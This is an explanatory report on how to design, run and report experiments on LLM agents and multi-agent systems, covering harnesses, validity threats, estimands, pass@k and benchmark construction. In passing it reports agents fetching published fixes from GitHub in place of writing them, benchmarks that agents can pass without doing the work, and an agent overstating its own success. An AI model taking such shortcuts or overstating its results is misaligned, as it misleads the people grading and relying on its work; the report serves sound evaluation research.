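# How to design, run and report experiments on LLM-based agents and multi-agent systems

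## What an agent evaluation is and which rules it inherits

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces text. An LLM agent is such a model joined to software that carries out the actions the model proposes, such as opening a file, running a test or sending a message, and feeds the results back so that the agent can work through a job in many steps. An agent evaluation is an experiment that measures what agents can do by setting them tasks with known success criteria and counting how many they complete. Companies run these experiments before they release a new version of a product. Researchers run them to find out whether one design, which may be a team of agents, works better than another.

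Much of the method for evaluating agents comes from empirical software engineering, which uses data to study how people and tools build software. Some of it is new because older experiments on software tools rarely involved tools that behave differently on each run and change their environment as they work.

### One run, from instruction to score

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a typical bug-fixing task, in which the agent must repair a login function that lets people in when the password field is empty. Such a *task* has a starting state (the code repository with the bug), an instruction (fix the bypass) and a success criterion. Here the criterion includes passing two tests, which check that the program rejects an empty password and a missing one, and recording a blocked login in the security log.

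The attempt begins when a fresh copy of the repository is ready and the *harness* receives the instruction. The harness, which some authors call the scaffold, is the software that runs the model in a loop, carries out its tool calls and manages its input. It first gives the *model* a text containing the instruction, a description of the available tools and some general guidance. The model then proposes an action, such as reading the files in the login folder. Nothing happens in the repository until the harness interprets the proposal, checks that the agent has permission and reads the files. The harness then adds their contents to the text for the next step. The loop continues through edits and test runs until the model signals that it has finished or the harness reaches a limit on steps or time.

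*When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this loop. At step t, the harness builds a context cₜ from the goal, the observations so far and any memory it keeps. The model's output is a random draw from a distribution that depends on this context, yₜ ~ M(· | cₜ). The harness turns yₜ into an action aₜ (or several, or none), and the environment moves from state eₜ to eₜ₊₁, which depends on eₜ and aₜ. The formula for the model's output does not include eₜ, so information about the repository reaches the model during the run only through cₜ, which the harness builds. An *agent* is therefore the model together with its harness.

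When the loop stops, a *grader* decides whether the attempt succeeded. The grader can be code, another model or a person. For the login bug, code runs the two tests and reads the log. The grader should check the state of the environment. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent says in its last message that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

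A *run* is one attempt by one system at one task, and its *trajectory* is the complete record of that attempt (model outputs, tool calls, tool results, messages). The *evaluation pipeline* is the code that starts the runs, grades them, logs them, calculates their cost and stores the results. Anthropic calls it the "evaluation harness", which is easy to confuse with the harness inside the agent. Anthropic also calls a single attempt a "trial". *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026), a comparison of three harnesses for coding agents, does the same, but uses "run" for one attempt at every task in a set. A reader who sees "ten runs" in a paper therefore has to check which meaning is intended. In this report, a run is always a single attempt, and a *full pass* is one run on every task of a benchmark.

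A *multi-agent system* consists of several agents, or several roles with separate contexts, that exchange messages to complete one task. One role might plan the repair while another writes the code. The notation above still applies, since the roles are just further calls to a model with different contexts. A *configuration* is the full set of choices that define the system under test: model, harness, prompts, tools, information and budget. Changing any of these produces a different configuration, even if the product name stays the same.

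### How this differs from a set of questions

Language models also take tests that look like school exams. The model receives a question and answers once, and a program compares the answer with a key. The model's answer doesn't change the question or affect the next one.

Each step an agent takes can change the conditions for the next. If the agent deletes a file at step 3, the file is missing at step 4. Each run therefore needs its own clean copy of the environment. Being able to act also lets an agent solve a task in ways the task's designer did not foresee. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking evaluation as written by finding a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected solution.

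Small differences early in a run can grow. Because the model's output is a random draw, one run may open the login code first and another the test file. Their contexts then differ, so all later outputs come from different distributions, and a wrong early guess can affect the next twenty steps. When Liu and Han repeated unchanged configurations on 45 hard tasks, the median share of tasks that switched between pass and fail was 13%.

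An agent's score also depends on the software that keeps the run going. In Liu and Han's experiments, the harness OpenCode scored 8 to 9 percentage points below the other two harnesses with one model, Qwen3.8-27B. OpenCode does not continue responses that hit a cap on output length, and the deficit was associated with such responses. OpenCode's search tools also download a program on first use, which fails without a network connection, so Liu and Han had to install it beforehand. Neither problem has much to do with skill at repairing software. Zhang and colleagues separately score whether a run ended normally with a result that the grader could read and whether it achieved the task. On a benchmark of multi-day workflows, the model Kimi K2.7 ended every run properly in the harness Codex CLI but scored 12 out of 100. In another harness, DeepAgents, it ended only 53% of its runs properly but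 scored 59.

The difference with the widest consequences is that the score belongs to a system, which includes both the model and the harness that runs it. Zhang and colleagues tested two models on 45 bug-fixing tasks, with four attempts at each. MiniMax M3 solved 63% in OpenCode and 31% in Codex CLI, while DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview solved 32% and 36%. Which model is better at fixing these bugs therefore depends on the harness.

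Researchers disagree about how large such effects usually are. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that on long tasks the harness often matters more than the choice among leading models. On a leaderboard they cite, six such models score within 4.9 points of each other in one harness, while Claude Opus 4.5 moves from 45.9% to 55.4% between two harnesses. This supports their claim less than it seems to, because it compares the spread among models of nearly equal strength with a single gap between harnesses. Liu and Han compared each harness difference with a repeat of the same configuration and found no harness consistently ahead. On their largest task set, they could rule out a difference of more than 5 points in eight of twelve comparisons. Their three harnesses were finished products used as shipped, and cruder harnesses may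 well differ more. On either view, a reported score is incomplete unless the harness is identified.

### Four ways to be wrong

Empirical software engineering has four standard categories for the errors that can spoil an experiment. Claes Wohlin and colleagues established them in their textbook on controlled experiments, adapting a scheme from social science methodology. Later studies, such as *A Dissection of the Test-Driven Development Process* (2016), routinely use them. In *Empirical Studies in Software Engineering*, Perry rephrases the categories as questions: whether we are testing what we mean to test, whether the results are due solely to our manipulations, whether our conclusions are justified, and what the results apply to. Liu and Han's paper contains an example of each involving agents.

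*Construct validity* is whether a score measures the ability it is said to measure. In Liu and Han's early runs, the agents had web access, and in 71% of the attempts with DeepSeek and Qwen models they fetched the published repair from GitHub. A high pass rate would have measured the ability to look up repairs rather than write them, so Liu and Han discarded these runs and cut off network access.

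*Internal validity* is whether the factor credited in a study really caused the observed difference. Liu and Han cite a comparison of five harnesses that shows the effect of the adapter, the code that connects a harness to the benchmark. One harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with the full one. An experimenter who tested only the minimal adapter would have blamed the harness for the 54 points lost because of the adapter.

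*Conclusion validity* is the extent to which the data and statistics support the stated conclusion. Liu and Han calculate that an experiment with 45 tasks detects a difference of a dozen points between two harnesses only about half the time, while one with 445 tasks detects a difference of about 5 points four times in five. Finding no difference with 45 tasks is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

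*External validity* is whether the result holds for other tasks, models, settings and times. OpenCode did badly with Qwen3.8-27B, but with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash it led the harness mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the 45 hard tasks and by under 2 points on the larger, easier set. A buyer who read only one of these results would choose the wrong harness for some other purpose.

Perry treats the four as a sequence in which each depends on the ones before it. This seems right for agents. If the score measures how well the agent finds published answers, statistical analysis cannot make it a measure of repair skill.

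*Standards of Validity and the Validity of Standards* (2018) argues that the scheme's categories have often become a "quick fix" at the end of papers, and recommends writing a clearer method section instead. This criticism applies even more strongly to agent evaluations, because someone had to catch the downloaded repairs and the faulty adapter while the runs could still be repeated.

### The SIGSOFT standards

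SIGSOFT, the software engineering group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), has turned methodological advice into checklists. Its *Empirical Standards for Software Engineering Research* (2020) explains that these were needed because reviewers each made up their own criteria, which authors could not know in advance. Over 50 volunteers joined the project, and teams of specialists drafted a standard for each research method, drawing on published guidance where it existed. Each standard divides the properties of a good study into essential, desirable and extraordinary ones, and lists acceptable deviations and criticisms that reviewers should not make. SIGSOFT now offers 19 standards, for authors planning a study as well as for reviewers.

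The top-level standard is ACM SIGSOFT's *The General Standard*, which covers all software engineering studies that collect and analyse data. Its essential requirements include a stated research question, a detailed account of data collection and analysis, and disclosure of all major limitations. It also forbids reviewers from demanding an arbitrary minimum sample size that no calculation supports.

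The most relevant checklist for agents is the one on benchmarking, which was a late addition. Hasselbring (2021) noted in *Benchmarking as Empirical Standard in Software Engineering Research* that the collection still had none. The current version requires enough repetitions to judge how stable the results are, a set-up that others can replicate, and a discussion of construct validity. All of these requirements apply to agents. The checklist also permits one or a few runs if earlier work has shown that a single run is enough, but this exception mostly doesn't apply to agents, because earlier work tends to show that a single run is not enough for them.

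### The guidelines of Baltes and colleagues

The SIGSOFT standards do not cover the peculiarities of language models, such as random outputs, secret training data, and commercial products that change while keeping the same name. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) is meant to fill this gap. It cites a check of 85 conference papers from 2024, of which eighteen used OpenAI models and came with code or data. Only five of the eighteen packages were complete enough to run, and none fully reproduced the original results.

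The guidelines began with a session at a 2024 meeting of empirical software engineers in Barcelona, which led to a position paper, Wagner, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2024), *Towards Evaluation Guidelines for Empirical Studies involving LLMs*. More people joined at a symposium in Copenhagen, and the group then met every two weeks. At least two co-authors worked on each part and others reviewed it. All 22 authors had to read the whole text and endorse every recommendation, and outside experts also commented. The group submitted the guidelines to a journal in August 2025 and last revised them in June 2026. The guidelines reflect considered agreement among specialists, and the examples in them are illustrations, not the results of a systematic review.

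Baltes and colleagues first sort studies by the role of the LLM. In four of their seven types it helps the researcher:

- as an annotator that labels text
- as a judge that rates software artifacts
- as a tool for synthesis that combines many sources
- as a simulated human subject

The other three types concern tools for software engineers. Researchers may study how engineers use LLMs, build a new tool around an LLM, or benchmark LLMs on standard tasks. A study can belong to several types. Most agent evaluations fall under benchmarking or new tools, and those that use a model to grade results also fall under judges.

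The eight guidelines are, in short:

1. Declare which LLM the study used, for what, and at which stage.
2. Report the model's version, configuration and any customizations.
3. Report the prompts and the design of the system around the model.
4. Report session traces, which for agents means the trajectories.
5. Choose baselines, benchmarks and metrics that fit the purpose of the study.
6. Test an open LLM too, so that readers have a point of comparison.
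7. Have people check what the LLM produces.
8. Report limitations and what the researchers did about them.

Each guideline separates what authors "must" do from what they "should" do. A "must" is a requirement for any study that intends to follow the guidelines. A "should" is a desirable practice, and authors who depart from it need to give a short justification if the departure could compromise validity or reproducibility. The musts typically require authors to disclose something, while the shoulds typically concern method, including the choice of baselines and statistical analyses.

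A weak experiment can therefore meet many of the musts if it is described completely. Baltes and colleagues state that the guidelines focus on what to report and how, and do not replace guidance on designing particular kinds of study. Researchers need other sources to decide how many bugs to include or how to give two systems a fair budget. The guidelines may still change. A tutorial on them at ESEIW (2026), a week of events on empirical software engineering in Munich, invited participants to discuss gaps and ambiguities.

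### An invented study

The later steps use the following example, in which all the numbers are invented. A researcher compares two configurations, a single agent and a team, on 200 bug-fixing tasks, each with a repository, an instruction and a set of tests. The team has three roles that all use the same model. A planner reads the bug report and writes a plan, a coder edits the repository, and a reviewer checks the change and can send it back. The single agent solves 60% of the tasks per attempt. The team solves 64% and uses three times as many tokens (the word fragments by which providers measure and price text). The researcher wants to claim that teamwork makes agents better at fixing bugs.

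In a single full pass with these rates, the team would solve 128 of the 200 tasks and the single agent 120. Teamwork may not be the reason for this eight-task gap. The tests may accept some incorrect repairs. The single agent might also have reached 64% with three times the tokens, in which case the larger budget would explain the gap. Running the same configuration again might change the result by eight tasks or more. Even if the gap is real, the researcher has tried only one model on one kind of work, so it may not appear with others.

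## Stating the claim and choosing what to measure

The invented study's claim that teamwork makes agents better at fixing bugs is too vague for any result to refute. It doesn't specify which bugs, which agents or how much better. Most claims of the form "our agents code better" have the same problem.

### Making the claim testable

Medical researchers use the term *estimand* for the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends defining it before collecting any data. The clinical trial guideline ICH E9(R1) requires the definition to specify five attributes: the population, the treatment, the outcome variable, the summary (such as a difference in means) and the handling of events that interfere with the treatment. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (Zhang, 2026), a review of how researchers evaluate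 agents' tools, applies these attributes to agents, where interfering events include infrastructure failures and runs that use up their token budget. If researchers wait until they have the data to decide whether the affected runs count as failures, their choice can shift the result.

For the example study, a testable claim has these parts, all invented:

- ability: repairing a reported bug in an existing repository without breaking anything that worked before
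- population of tasks: bugs that users have reported in open-source Python projects, of which the 200 tasks are a sample
- compared systems: the single agent and the three-role team, each in a fixed configuration
- varied factor: the division of work into roles, including the extra tokens this takes, with the same model and tools on both sides
- outcome: the share of attempts that pass the tests
- smallest difference that matters: 5 percentage points

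The claim then becomes one that the study could disprove, namely that dividing the work among a planner, a coder and a reviewer raises this model's success rate on such bugs by at least 5 percentage points over a single agent.

The claim concerns the team as a user would deploy it, so the team's extra tokens are part of what the experiment varies. Zhang calls the average difference in success rates the total effect, τ = E[μ_team(x) − μ_single(x)], where μ(x) is a system's chance of solving task x and E is the average over the population of tasks. Whether a team is the best use of a fixed sum of money is a separate question, and answering it requires a spending cap set in advance.

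The 5 points come from a calculation with invented prices. Suppose a run costs $2 with the single agent and $6 with the team, and a correct repair is worth $80. The team costs $4 more per run, so it must solve at least 5 more bugs per hundred (4/80) to pay for itself. The four-point gap in the example is too small for that, even if it is real. A significance test would not show this shortfall, since very small differences become significant in large enough samples, as *SafeLLM4SE* (2026) warns.

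Researchers should fix this threshold before they see results. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), a study of code review, set its threshold in its plan at an odds ratio of 1.15 per tenfold increase in repository size, because a smaller effect would change the share it measured by less than one percentage point. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark for models that act as graders, set its threshold after the first results were in and disclosed this. The disclosure helps, but readers still cannot rule out that the results influenced the threshold.

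### Claims about a model, a harness or a whole system

People read the same agent score as a property of the model, as a sign of the field's progress on a benchmark, or as a property of the agent. Zhang and colleagues, who argue for disclosing the harness, consider only the last reading well defined. To compare models, they recommend either running every model in one harness, which gives a ranking valid for that harness, or running every model in several harnesses and separating the model's contribution from the harness's.

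Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, calculated how much difference the type of claim makes. They analysed 30,859 runs from 22 benchmarks and estimated how reliably each benchmark ranks its entrants, on a scale from 0 to 1. For fixed combinations of model and harness, reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994. For the underlying models it was between 0.148 and 0.841. Their formula for ranking models on one benchmark explains the gap:

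reliability = V_M / (V_M + V_MT/t + V_MH/h + V_e/(t·h))

V_M is the variance between models that persists across tasks and harnesses. V_MT is the variance that arises because some models suit some tasks better, V_MH is the corresponding variance for harnesses, and V_e is the remaining noise. The benchmark has t tasks and h harnesses. Adding tasks shrinks every term with t in its denominator, but only adding harnesses shrinks V_MH/h. Hardy and colleagues estimate that even infinitely many similar tasks would raise the reliability of these model rankings by at most 0.097.

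The example study compares two harness designs that use the same model. It can support a claim about these two systems, but a claim about teamwork in general would need more models and more than one team design. It can't support a claim about the model, because both systems use the same one.

### The measurement model

We cannot directly observe the ability to fix bugs, so any score for it depends on a *measurement model*, which *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) defines as a statistical model that links unobservable constructs to observable data. Hardy and colleagues use one in which the log-odds that a run succeeds are the sum of effects for the task, the LLM, the harness and their pairings. An LLM's ability is the part that stays the same across tasks and harnesses. A plain pass rate also depends on a measurement model, though few papers write it down. That model assumes that all tasks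 deserve equal weight, that the tests recognize a correct repair and that a failed run reflects a lack of skill.

*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) proposes making the link explicit with a four-level framework adapted from political science. In the example study, the background concept is everything people might mean by being good at fixing bugs, including writing tidy code and asking sensible questions of the person who reported the fault. The systematized concept is an explicit definition, here that the fault is gone and all other behaviour is intact, which gives two yes/no indicators for each run. The measurement instruments are the tasks, the tests and the rule that a run succeeds only if both indicators are yes. The measurements are the resulting scores.

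Separating the levels lets people argue about the definition without reading the test code. For example, a maintainer may object to the definition because it accepts repairs that nobody can understand. If the tests miss a broken feature, the problem is in the instruments. Wallach and colleagues think machine-learning researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instruments. Benchmarks of mathematical reasoning, for instance, start from definitions as different as problem-solving ability and potential contributions to mathematical research. Baltes and colleagues argue that even the word "bug" contains hidden theory, since a dataset of bugs reflects the views of the people who labelled them.

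Researchers can also test the link with data. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), scores on two mathematics benchmarks should correlate with each other (convergent validity), and more strongly than they do with scores on geography or history trivia (discriminant validity). If all the scores correlate equally, the benchmarks may only measure a general ability to do well on benchmarks.

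### A review of 445 benchmarks

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how well the makers of language-model benchmarks establish this link. The study started with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search left 2,189, a language model cut these to 522, and 29 expert reviewers kept 445. The reviewers then recorded what each benchmark was meant to measure, its tasks and metrics, and what its authors claimed.

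Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined the phenomenon they measured, but nearly half of these definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. In 12.3% of the benchmarks, all the items came from whatever data was easy to get, and in another 27.0%, some did. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4% offered evidence of construct validity.

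These figures are approximate. When two reviewers read the same 46 papers, their average agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper, and its corpus ends in 2024, so the percentages may not hold for today's agent benchmarks.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, each with a checklist:

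1. Define the phenomenon.
2. Measure it and nothing else.
3. Choose representative tasks.
4. Acknowledge the limits of reused data.
5. Prepare for contamination, which occurs when test items turn up in training data.
6. Use statistics to compare models.
7. Analyse the errors.
8. Justify the benchmark's construct validity.

They demonstrate the list on GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school word problems, and conclude that it is generally valid for grade-school mathematics but less clearly so for "logical reasoning". Its creators name two sources of difficulty, reading comprehension and logical reasoning, but do not measure them separately. Arithmetic errors can also lower the score, although arithmetic is not the target, and there is no error analysis. A bug-fixing score also combines several abilities. An agent may fail because it cannot find the faulty file, write the repair or produce a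 patch in the required format, and only the formatting failure is clearly irrelevant to bug-fixing ability.

### Success, completion, cost, time and calibration

The *success rate* is the share of runs that meet the success criterion, averaged over tasks. It suits tasks where a half-finished job is worth little, such as most bug repairs.

The *completion rate* is the share of a task's required steps that the agent completed. *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026), a study of agents that operate graphical interfaces, reports it beside the success rate. It is useful for showing how far the agents got when nearly every run fails, but it is a poor substitute for the success rate. In *scBench-Long* (2026), a benchmark of long biological analyses, only 125 of 1,068 runs passed, but graders using a rubric gave some points to all but two. Passing runs averaged 75.9% on the rubric and failing runs 58.7%. A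 reader who saw only the rubric scores would think the agents were far more useful than they were.

A success rate should be reported with *cost*, because systems that solve equally many tasks can differ greatly in price. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) tested three harnesses with two models on 50 tasks. Pass rates differed by at most 8 points, but tokens per solved task differed by a factor of 40. The usual summary is cost per success, the total cost of all runs divided by the number of successes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the total has to include failed attempts and the effort of reviewing results. Without the cost of review, the invented prices give $3.33 per repair for the single agent ($2/0.60) and $9.38 for the team ($6/0.64). The team's additional repairs cost far more than its average, at $100 each ($4/0.04).

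*Time* matters when someone is waiting for the result. It doesn't always rise with cost, since roles that work in parallel may use more tokens and still finish sooner. It also depends on the hardware and how busy the model's provider is, so both systems should run under the same conditions.

*Calibration* is the match between an agent's stated confidence and its actual success. It is the right outcome to measure when an agent must decide whether to hand a job to a person. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), a Gemini agent that judged work after it was done predicted a success rate of 77% when the true rate was 22%. A common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, which researchers calculate by grouping runs by stated confidence and averaging the gaps between confidence and success rate. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own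 Failure?*, reduced this error from 0.42 to below 0.12 by training an agent on the outcomes of whole runs. The trained agent mostly recognized which tasks it would fail, but was less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Low error alone is not enough, because an agent that always states its average success rate is perfectly calibrated but gives no help in deciding which jobs to hand over.

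### At least one success, or all of them

Agents often get several attempts at the same kind of task. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. For k = 1, both equal the ordinary success rate.

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the standard estimator for pass@k. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, a benchmark of simulated customer service, introduced pass^k with a matching one. For a task with n runs and c successes:

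pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Suppose an agent succeeds in 6 of 10 runs of a task, and k = 3. There are C(10, 3) = 120 possible sets of three runs. Four of these sets contain only failures, because C(4, 3) = 4, so pass@3 is 1 − 4/120 = 0.967. Twenty contain only successes, because C(6, 3) = 20, so pass^3 is 20/120 = 0.167. The researcher calculates both values for each task and then averages each over all tasks.

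Inserting the observed rate of 0.6 into the formulas for independent attempts gives biased estimates, 1 − 0.4³ = 0.936 for pass@k and 0.6³ = 0.216 for pass^k. Both (1−p)³ and p³ are curves that bend upwards, so random errors in the observed rate raise their average. This makes the shortcut too low on average for pass@k and too high for pass^k. Both the shortcut and the unbiased estimator are in use, so readers need to check which one produced a reported number. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of business workflows with 20 runs per task, gives both for pass^k.

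The estimators also depend on conditions that are easy to violate. Every attempt must start from the same clean state, and n must count runs, not tests within a run. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) describes an agent that made a single submission and passed 4 of its 10 tests. Counting those tests as runs gives a "pass@5" of 0.976, even though the agent solved nothing. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) notes that the estimate varies widely and rankings become unstable as k approaches n, so n should be well above k.

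Agents with the same average success rate can differ in how consistently they solve each task. An agent that always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest has a success rate of 50%, and so does one that solves every task half the time. But pass^3, the chance of solving a task in all three attempts, is 50% for the first and 12.5% for the second. Real agents lie in between. In τ-bench's retail domain, an agent using GPT-4o solved about 61% of tasks per attempt and about 25% in all eight attempts. If every task had the same 61% chance of being solved, the second figure would be about 2%, so the agent must have been dependable on some tasks and erratic on others.

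In *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk*, the engineer Marc Brooker objects that pass@k makes weak agents look good. He compares such an agent to a twenty-sided die that succeeds on one face. Its success rate is 5%, but its pass@100, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries, is 99.4%. People who use agents rarely accept so many failures, and jobs with many steps require every step to work. As k grows, pass@k approaches the share of tasks that the agent has any chance of solving.

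The objection holds for products whose users see one answer, but not where a reliable checker can pick out the good attempt and extra attempts are cheap, an exception Brooker accepts. Results from Chen and colleagues show how much the checker contributes. Their model Codex-S solved 37.7% of programming problems with one attempt. With 100 attempts, it solved 77.5% when the benchmark's own tests selected the answer, but only 44.5% when the model's own probabilities did. Most of the gain depended on tests that a programmer with an unsolved problem would not have.

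Pass@k is also the right measure for claims about whether an agent can do something at all. If the worry is that an agent could break into a network, one success in a hundred attempts may be enough. Developers also use pass@k to find behaviour that further training might make more frequent, although *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) cautions that it neither predicts nor limits performance after training. Training can even raise pass@1 and lower pass@64, when the model comes to repeat its usual approach and no longer produces unlikely ones. *What Broke & Why* (2026) therefore advises matching the measure to the claim and never switching between measures without saying so. The success rate per attempt fits the example study best, because a developer with a new bug has no complete set of tests for choosing among ten patches.

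### Pass/fail or graded credit

A pass/fail grade records only whether a run met the success criterion. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, investigated how much this loss of information contributes to *saturation*, the point at which a benchmark no longer separates the best systems. They re-scored published runs from eight benchmarks and sorted the top ten systems on each into tiers, which are groups of systems that can't be distinguished using the data.

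Their clearest case is ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests with numerical scores. The top ten models form three tiers when compared by contest score. All ten tie when the same runs are graded pass/fail against the median human contestant, even though nearly half of all runs beat that contestant. Raising the passing score to the contest winner's level separates recent models into two tiers but gives 89% of the older models zero on every task. Partial credit below the human level doesn't help either, because the leading models differ in how far they exceed it.

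Dong and colleagues therefore propose a graded score. A run that fails a basic validity check scores 0. For any other run, the score is

s = min(3, max(0, log(J/J_base) / log(J_ref/J_base)))

where J is the measured quantity, such as running time, J_base is a weak baseline and J_ref is a strong reference solution. Suppose that a database query takes 80 seconds at baseline and 20 seconds in the reference solution. An agent that brings it down to 40 seconds scores 0.5, one that matches the reference scores 1, and one that reaches 10 seconds scores 1.5.

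The score should not depend on the unit, so it can only use the ratio J/J_base, and the credit for two successive improvements should equal the sum of their separate credits. Among continuous functions, only a logarithm meets both requirements. The cap of 3 is a convention that prevents one task from dominating the average. Without it, a single task in the SWE-fficiency benchmark, where the expert's speedup was only 1.001, would account for a third of the total score. Dong and colleagues use a linear version for quantities without a natural zero.

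Graded credit does not always separate agents better than pass/fail grades. On MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, pass/fail grades separated the leaders into four tiers and graded scores into only three. Graded credit also requires a task that produces a quantity to grade. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, the tests for 18 of 89 tasks compare a quantity with a threshold. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of real GitHub issues, none of 30 sampled tasks had such a test. The top ten on that benchmark lie within 3.6 points of each other, and separating them requires more tasks, more runs and tests with fewer errors.

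Graded scores are harder to interpret than success rates. A success rate of 60% means that six attempts in ten worked, but a mean graded score of 1.0 can mean that every run matched the reference, or that a third of the runs scored 3 and the rest failed. The graded score also changes whenever someone replaces the baseline or the reference. To address this, Dong and colleagues freeze both with a date, report the share of valid runs first and report cost separately.

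Turning a continuous score into a pass/fail grade also involves arbitrary choices. In *EverydayBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday digital work, a run passes if it scores at least 85% overall and at least 3 out of 5 on every component. Moving the overall cutoff between 75% and 90% had little effect on the ranking of 19 systems. But one system ranked seventeenth by mean score and eighth by pass rate, so its typical work was poor even though a fair number of its runs were good enough to use. In *Messier* (2026), choosing between a pass rate and a mean score changed the agents' scores much more than their rankings. On one legal benchmark, 0.17% of runs passed every check and the average run passed 29% of checks, but both measures ranked the agents almost identically.

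Pass/fail is the better choice for the example study. Tests of a bug repair do not produce a quantity like running time, and scoring by the share of tests passed would give credit to patches that leave the bug in place.

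## Building the tasks and their environments

The example study needs 200 tasks that represent the bugs users report in open-source Python projects. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 such tasks that OpenAI published in August 2024, was an obvious source until recently, but OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons: many tasks have tests that reject correct fixes, and some of the solutions were in the leading models' training data. Both problems come from how the tasks were built, and a researcher who builds a new set can easily repeat them.

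### Two conditions for a valid task

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, state two conditions for trusting an agent benchmark. *Task validity* means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability that the task targets. *Outcome validity* means that a positive grade truly indicates success. Together they form a chain:

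ability ⇔ success at the task ⇔ positive grade

Task validity and outcome validity can each fail in two ways. A bug-fixing task lacks task validity if an agent can look up the repair, or if a missing package makes the repair impossible. It lacks outcome validity if a wrong repair passes the tests or a correct one fails them.

Zhu and colleagues turned these conditions into their Agentic Benchmark Checklist by studying 17 benchmarks that major AI companies use or that had won awards at academic conferences. They also studied the frameworks for running these benchmarks, published reports of the benchmarks' faults, and good practice in software testing, and added lessons from benchmarks they had built. The checklist has one part for each condition and a third part on reporting, which covers how to present scores when a benchmark cannot fully meet a condition.

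Zhu and colleagues then audited ten of the benchmarks and ran experiments to confirm the faults they found. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in reporting. In the airline part of τ-bench, some customers ask for things the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. An agent that returned empty responses passed 38% of the tasks, while an agent using GPT-4o passed 35%. On SWE-Lancer, an agent could score 100% without completing any of the programming jobs. Weak test inputs in KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, inflated scores by 31 percentage points. Applying the checklist to CVE-Bench, a security benchmark, reduced an overestimate by 33 points. The ten were chosen for popularity and variety, so the proportions don't generalize to all agent benchmarks. Less popular benchmarks may well be worse, because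 they have fewer users who might notice a fault.

*Code Benchmarks Should Prioritize Rigor, Reliability, and Reproducibility* (2025), a position paper by Cao and colleagues, presents a broader checklist called HOW2BENCH. The paper is based on a survey of 672 code benchmarks from about a decade, which found a systematic gap between the practices benchmark builders know about and those they follow. The checklist has 55 items to address this gap. Cao and colleagues do not expect a benchmark to satisfy every item. The list is meant to help find the most serious gaps and make trade-offs explicit. Zhu and colleagues wrote a separate checklist for agents because earlier advice, including advice on code benchmarks, mostly concerned tasks without multi-step work in an environment.

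### From a population to an instruction

The researcher first defines the population of tasks that the claim covers, then turns that definition into a rule for including or excluding candidate tasks. In *Benchmark Factory*, Shahidi, Poon and colleagues (2026) describe a system at Meta in which the rule is a database query. An agent writes the query to select code changes made by the company's own engineers, and each selected change becomes a task. A badly chosen rule shows up in the pass rates. When they deliberately selected changes of at most five lines to a single file, every model passed between 91% and 95% of the tasks, and any two models differed on at most three of the 57 tasks.

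The researcher can then sample existing problems or commission new ones. The original SWE-bench of 2023 sampled resolved issues from 12 Python projects on GitHub and paired each with the pull request (the proposed code change) that had resolved it, which also supplied the tests. Sampling is cheap, and the problems are real. But developers write such tests to confirm one particular change, while a benchmark needs tests that accept any correct change. Issues and pull requests also grow out of long discussions between contributors, as OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* points out, so the description, the code and the tests often fail to match.

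For commissioned tasks, experts write both the problem and its solution. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh et al., 2026) describes a benchmark of 100 tasks that engineers wrote for codebases they knew well. Each engineer first submitted a draft with the exact repository version, the instruction and a grading plan, and built the task only after a reviewer approved the draft. Thirty-nine engineers took part, but the final 100 tasks came from only 17 of them. Commissioning tasks gives more control over quality but costs much more per task. It also makes the tasks less representative of a wider population of tasks, because they reflect what a few engineers consider a realistic request.

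The example study's claim is about bugs that users reported, so sampled tasks fit it better. ExpertCrowd gives its task writers one option that combines the advantages of both methods. The writer picks an issue that is still open and writes the first solution to it, so the report is real and the solution is not public. However, unresolved issues may be unusually hard or unimportant, so the researcher would need to compare them with resolved ones.

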